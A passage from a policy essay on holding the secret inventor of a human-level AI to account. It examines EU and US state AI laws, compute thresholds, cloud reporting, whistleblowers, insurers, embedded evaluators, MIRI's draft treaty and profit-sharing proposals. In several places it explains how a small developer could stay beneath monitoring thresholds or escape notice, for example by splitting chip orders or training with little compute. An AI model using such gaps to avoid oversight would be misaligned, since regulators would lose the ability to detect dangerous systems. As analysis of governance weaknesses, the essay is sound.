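A government's protection could also make the inventor a target for other governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states will act to stop a rival from seeking dominance through AI. A country with superintelligence might be able to disarm the others, so they would have to act before it succeeded. They could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that covertly spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope that the threat alone will deter every state from trying.

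They have large national projects in mind. But if an inventor moved a human-level AI into an American laboratory, China might reasonably see the move as the start of such a project, and Washington would be just as alarmed if the inventor chose Beijing.

The main objection is that rivals can sabotage only what they can find. Nuclear missiles and test explosions are hard to hide, but progress in AI may come from an idea that satellites can't detect. Saboteurs also can't be sure that they have destroyed every copy of the weights. A state that fears it has missed something might wait too long, or attack a project that was never close to success. The objection is strong if the system runs on one gaming card in a spare room, but weaker if it needs thousands of chips, because rivals can then watch a building, a power supply and a cloud company's staff.

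If there is no data centre to attack, the obvious target is the inventor. Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who designed long-range guns, ran a small private company and sold his skills to several governments. In 1980 he went to prison in the United States for illegally exporting arms to South Africa. He later worked on a giant gun for Iraq, and in March 1990 somebody shot him dead outside his flat in Brussels. Nobody has been convicted, but many people suspect Israeli intelligence.

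Bull's death suggests that living in a peaceful country offers little protection once a capable state wants the work to stop. An inventor could make murder less useful by leaving a sealed copy of the method with someone trustworthy, so that the discovery would survive, though thieves could then steal the method from either person.

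## What institutions could hold the inventor to account?

Secrecy orders and seizure can stop an inventor or take the system away, but they don't make the inventor answer for how the system is used. Holding the inventor to account requires someone outside to learn that the system exists, judge whether it is dangerous and have the power to act. Several AI laws now give officials part of this job, and two hypothetical cases show whom these laws cover.

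In one case, a single person with no revenue trains a capable system with 10²³ operations and releases nothing. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, the run would take 32 H100 chips about three months and cost about $210,000. In the other case, a ten-person firm with little revenue rents chips for a run of just over 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 32,000 chips three months and cost about $210 million.

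### What four AI laws require

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law's whistleblower rules also start in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to meet its rules on safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts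 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table assumes that each inventor works somewhere the law applies.

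| Rule | One person, 10²³ operations, nothing released | Ten-person firm, just over 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU: presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | No, but the system might qualify because of its abilities | Yes |
| EU: duty to notify the AI Office | Not because of its computing | Yes, if the Act covers what the firm does with the model |
| EU: purely internal use | Probably exempt if the person only studies the system, doubtful otherwise | Probably covered, but the question is open |
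| California SB 53 | Nothing | Incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection, no false statements about catastrophic risk, and a short public report if it releases the model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Incident reports within 72 hours, no false statements, and the same short report on release |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nothing | The same as New York, plus whistleblower protection |

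The European Commission (2025) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The firm's model used ten times that many. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also gives the provider two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its model has passed the threshold.

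The lone inventor is right at the edge of a lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave more than 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can produce language, or pictures or video from text. The Act also treats a model as a systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can make that designation itself. A real human-level AI would probably qualify however little computing its training took. Neither route helps much if the inventor keeps quiet, because the Commission would have to hear of the system from somebody else.

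### Does private use count?

The EU's duties mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen without a public release if the provider builds the model into its own system and starts using that system. An exception applies if the provider uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose a systemic risk.

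An inventor who secretly uses the AI to write software for customers would probably fail the first condition. If the AI is at human level, the inventor would probably fail the third as well.

However, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, describes the whole question as open because the Act doesn't explicitly include models and systems used only inside a company. He thinks the Act generally covers them, with a narrow exemption for those developed and used solely for scientific research. An inventor could claim that exemption while only studying the system, but not while trading shares on its advice. Pistillo also notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. On the figures used earlier, a secret has a 22% chance of lasting that long, so a law that applied only after release would often come too late.

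The state laws deal with internal use more clearly, but they require little of a small firm. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A small firm that keeps its model to itself therefore has nothing to publish. Only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

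The firm must still report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If someone steals a copy of a human-level AI and no one is hurt as a result, the firm doesn't have to report it. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, again only for large developers. A ten-person firm that failed to report an incident would break all three laws but would not face any of these fines.

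The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the firm earned its first billion dollars in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's audit requirement would begin 90 days later. A secret that lasts four months on average would probably have ended by then. The firm would count as large sooner if a big company took control of it, because that company's revenue would be included.

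These laws apply much better to a small circle inside a large laboratory. The laboratory must explain how it manages the risks of internal use and send its summaries to the state. But if only the circle knows what the newest system can do, the summaries depend on facts its members supply. A $1 million fine for lying would be trivial compared with the value of the system.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it covers only these six companies, so it does not apply to either hypothetical case.

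### Why lawmakers count operations and dollars

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also recognised that such companies might one day build catastrophically dangerous models, and that the state might then need another law.

Legislators asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A test based on computing power meets all three criteria fairly well, because developers plan how much they will use, the amount is a single number, and whoever supplied the chips has records. A test based on ability does worse, because developers can't be sure what a model will do until they have trained it,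 and outsiders can't test a system they don't know exists.

Counting operations works as long as all dangerous models take a lot of computation to train, so it fails for an inventor who finds a method that needs much less. The run Byrnes has in mind, at 2 × 10²² operations, would use a fifth of the EU's lowest figure. If the system learned mostly from its own experience, it might also fall outside the state laws' definition of a foundation model, which requires training on "a broad data set".

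Ordinary progress will weaken the thresholds too. If better algorithms keep cutting the necessary computing by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²³ in a little over six years. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would bring in many harmless models. In July 2025, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10²³ operations or more, and another 126 that might have been. Officials could probably review a few hundred models, but they would also have to test them well enough to recognize a transformative one.

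### Lawsuits and prosecution

The three state laws leave people's other legal duties in place. Under negligence law, anyone whose carelessness harms others may have to pay for the damage, whatever their revenue or computing power. Criminal law also applies to an inventor who uses the system to commit fraud or break into computers.

Victims and prosecutors would normally learn of the system only after it had done harm, and perhaps not even then. Someone who lost money to an unknown AI might blame a human thief. A court can sometimes order a person to stop before any harm happens, but somebody has to know enough to ask for the order.

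Lawsuits also do little to deter people who couldn't pay. Suppose an inventor's system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected damage of $10 million a year. If the inventor owns only $200,000, they can lose no more than that in court, so their expected loss is $2,000 a year. A safety measure costing $100,000 would be well worth it for everyone else, but not for an inventor who cares only about money. Prison threatens rich and poor alike, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent or serious recklessness, and this inventor may believe the system is safe.

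### What a cloud company would notice

A company that rents out chips learns the size of a training run before it begins. An order for 32,000 chips from a ten-person firm would stand out. The rental company could ask what the chips were for, refuse the order or tell officials.

An order for 32 chips would look like many others. The cloud company would see only how many chips the customer used and for how long, and could infer little from that about what the model can do. A customer could also split a larger order between several companies, though training one model across distant buildings is harder. An inventor with one gaming card would never contact a cloud company.

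In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The proposal would not have covered an American inventor. A rule could cover every customer, but it would also give officials a list of businesses' confidential projects. Some of the largest cloud companies also build their own AI, so the inventor would be revealing a promising project to a competitor.

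### Whistleblowers need a second person

A colleague may know about the system before any outsider and understand it better than any official. California protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial public danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

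Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. A ten-person firm may have nobody whose job fits the definition, and a co-founder may not be an employee. Only large developers must provide a way to report concerns anonymously, and in a firm that small everyone would probably guess who had complained anyway.

If the training run used less than 10²⁶ operations, these special protections don't apply. An employee would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. Building a human-level AI with 10²³ operations may be reckless without breaking any law.

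If each colleague who saw a serious danger had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of nine colleagues would speak up is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. With one partner it is 10%, and with none it is zero. The 61% figure is probably too high, since people in a small firm tend to have similar hopes for it and own shares in it.

California's attorney general can pass a report on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a thief is less likely to find the system by reading a warning about it.

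### Investors and insurers

The ten-person firm needs about $210 million before it can start, so its investors can ask questions early. They could pay in stages, require outside tests or insist on a board seat. But they could also profit from speed and secrecy. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars while revealing very little. The lone inventor might not need investors at all, because $210,000 could come from savings or a mortgage.

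An insurer has better reasons to care about safety, because it pays for accidents and gets no share of the profits. It could charge less to a firm that allowed independent testing, or refuse to cover one that did not. However, insurers usually estimate risks from past losses, and human-level AI has caused none. Policies also limit payouts, so an insurer that would pay at most $10 million has little reason to distinguish between a $10 million accident and a $1 billion one.

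A government could make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear power plants. That works because a plant needs a licence to operate and is impossible to hide. An inventor who keeps the system secret wouldn't buy the policy.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

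Such evaluators could learn of a new system while it was still in training. An auditor under the Illinois law would visit much less often. The law usefully bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer from making payment depend on the result. But it requires only one audit a year, mainly to check that the developer is following the act and its own safety framework. If a secret lasts four months and the annual audit is equally likely to fall on any date, the audit has only a one in three chance of taking place during those months.

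An evaluator who is always in the building could still miss a project that a few people wanted to hide. To find it, the evaluator would need to see how the company was using all its chips and be free to question any employee. The pledges don't by themselves give an evaluator the power to stop a training run. Unless the contract grants further powers, the evaluator may only be able to warn the company's leaders, who might be the people keeping the secret.

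Neither pledge covers the two hypothetical cases. A small firm could voluntarily invite an evaluator, but the inventors who most need evaluation seem least likely to ask for it.

### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered, monitored place.

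The ten-person firm's run would be a hundred times over the limit. The lone inventor's run would be legal but monitored, and its 32 chips would have to be registered. Inspectors could therefore learn of both projects before training began, and could stop the firm.

But someone using Byrnes's method could train on ten H100s in about two months. The training would use enough computing to require monitoring, but ten chips are too few to require registration, so officials might never find out. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the only measure discussed here that could stop the inventor from finding the method.

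It is also the most intrusive. Inspectors can count chips, but research can take place in a notebook or a conversation. To find a lone inventor, a government might have to read researchers' messages, question their friends and search their homes. It could use the same powers against political opponents. Researchers might abandon useful work because they couldn't tell whether it was legal. For example, a technique that halves the cost of running a medical AI might also bring superintelligence closer.

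MIRI argues that large sacrifices would be justified because superintelligence could cause human extinction. People who think that danger is remote will find the sacrifices far too large. Even those who accept the aim might doubt that the ban would work, since one country outside the coalition could offer the inventor a laboratory. American courts might also reject a law against publishing ideas. A middle course would be to control chips and ask researchers to withhold certain results, as physicists did in 1940, but that would depend on the inventor's cooperation.

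### Promises made in advance

An inventor could make binding promises before knowing whether the work will succeed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. Signing early costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much. An inventor who already has a working system would expect to give up much more by signing.

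In one illustrative version, the company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's output. It pays 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, payments start when profits exceed $120 billion. A company earning $2.4 trillion would pay about $250 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

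The clause would require no payment from an inventor who secretly earned $10 million a month, because that is only a thousandth of the profit at which payments start. Outsiders would also learn nothing about the system from the clause until the profits appeared in somebody's accounts. Because the clause covers only who benefits from the AI, a charity due to receive the money could sue for it but couldn't order a safety test.

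*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading both profits and control. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. Other governments would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend its property.

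Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would leave out nearly everybody else. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96. Bostrom acknowledges that both distributions are extremely unequal and that people in poor countries would have little influence in either case.

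The inventor could list a company on the stock market or sell the system to a company that already had public shareholders. Investors would learn of the system when the company offered them shares, and could then question the directors or vote them out. But their power would depend on the voting rules. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. An inventor with one million founders' shares would then outvote investors holding 900 million ordinary shares. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too.

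A government's promise not to seize the company could give a frightened inventor a reason to come forward. A later government might break that promise, so Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that the host countries could seize them in response. That would do little to protect an inventor whose whole system fits on one computer at home.
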